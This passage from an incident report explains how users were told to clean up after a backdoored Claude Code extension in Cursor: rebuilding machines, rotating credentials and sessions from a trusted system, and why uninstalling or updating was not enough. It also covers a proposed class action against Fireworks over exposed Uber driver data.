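Cursor also told users to assess whether to rebuild the machine by erasing it and reinstalling the operating system. The scripts remove what the malicious code is known to have created, but they can't be expected to find a program that an intruder installed by hand under an unknown name. Rebuilding makes most sense where an intruder could have logged in, for example because SSH was already on or the user had started Cursor as administrator. The scripts are probably enough for a laptop where SSH was off throughout and the logs contain nothing unusual.

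Anyone who rebuilds a machine should be careful about restoring a full backup made after the attack. The attacker's key and some of the startup entries were in ordinary user folders, so the backup could put them back on the clean machine.

### Changing credentials from a trusted machine

The last step is to replace the credentials and end the login sessions accessible from the affected machine, because an intruder who logged in could have copied passwords, access keys and private SSH keys.

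Sessions are on the list because someone who copies a session token may be able to use the account without the password. The browser stores this token when a user logs in to a website, to keep them logged in. Changing the password doesn't always cancel the token, so users should also look for an option to sign out everywhere.

Cursor told users to make these changes from a trusted system. An intruder who still had access to the affected laptop could record each new password as the user typed it, and the user would have to change the passwords again. A developer with only one computer could use a colleague's, or clean or rebuild their own first.

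### Why uninstalling or updating was not enough

Most people would respond to a bad extension by uninstalling it or installing a newer version, but parts of the backdoor did not depend on the extension. Cursor's other steps cover those parts, and each has its own limits:

| Action | What it fixes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstall the extension | The malicious code stops running when Cursor starts | The key, the tunnel script and the startup entries |
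| Update to a clean version | The same, and Claude Code stays available | The same |
| Delete the key by hand | The attacker can no longer log in with it | The script and startup entries, and a tampered copy that could add the key again |
| Run the cleanup scripts | The known parts of the backdoor are gone | Anything an intruder installed by hand |
| Rebuild the machine | Unknown programs are gone as well | Copied credentials that still work |
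| Change credentials and end sessions | Stolen copies stop working | Everything on the machine itself |

Automatic updates could also hide the problem. If an editor replaced the tampered copy with 2.1.314 on October 30, its extensions pane would have shown a clean, current version of Claude Code the next day, even though the attacker's key was still on the computer. A user who checked only that pane would have had no reason to investigate, so Cursor's advice depends on what someone installed during the window, not what they have now.

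### Legal action and Fireworks' response

The break-ins at Fireworks led to a lawsuit, but it concerns Uber drivers, not Cursor's users. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) reports that a former Uber driver from Illinois sued Fireworks, the only defendant, on November 17 in federal court in Northern California. The case is a proposed class action, meaning the driver is asking the court for permission to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

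The complaint alleges that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the cloud storage that held images of drivers' licenses, and that its safeguards were inadequate for such sensitive data. Bot Mutiny reviewed only the complaint, so its report does not include any response from Fireworks. The case could matter to Cursor's users if it produces documents about how Fireworks stored its customers' keys. It would not determine who was responsible for the extension, because the attacker reached the marketplace with a credential from Cursor's own systems.

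David's timeline shows that Uber also filed notices about the data with state attorneys general on November 10. US state laws commonly require companies to report the exposure of driver's license numbers. A tampered extension triggers the same duty only if the attacker obtained personal data that the law covers.

Fireworks reported the intrusions to law enforcement, according to 杨, and revoked or replaced the credentials and service accounts involved. It also temporarily turned off the self-service tools customers use to upload and download datasets for training and running large batches of requests, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. These restrictions make it harder for an intruder to copy customers' data out of Fireworks, but they would not have protected the storage bucket, which belonged to Cursor.
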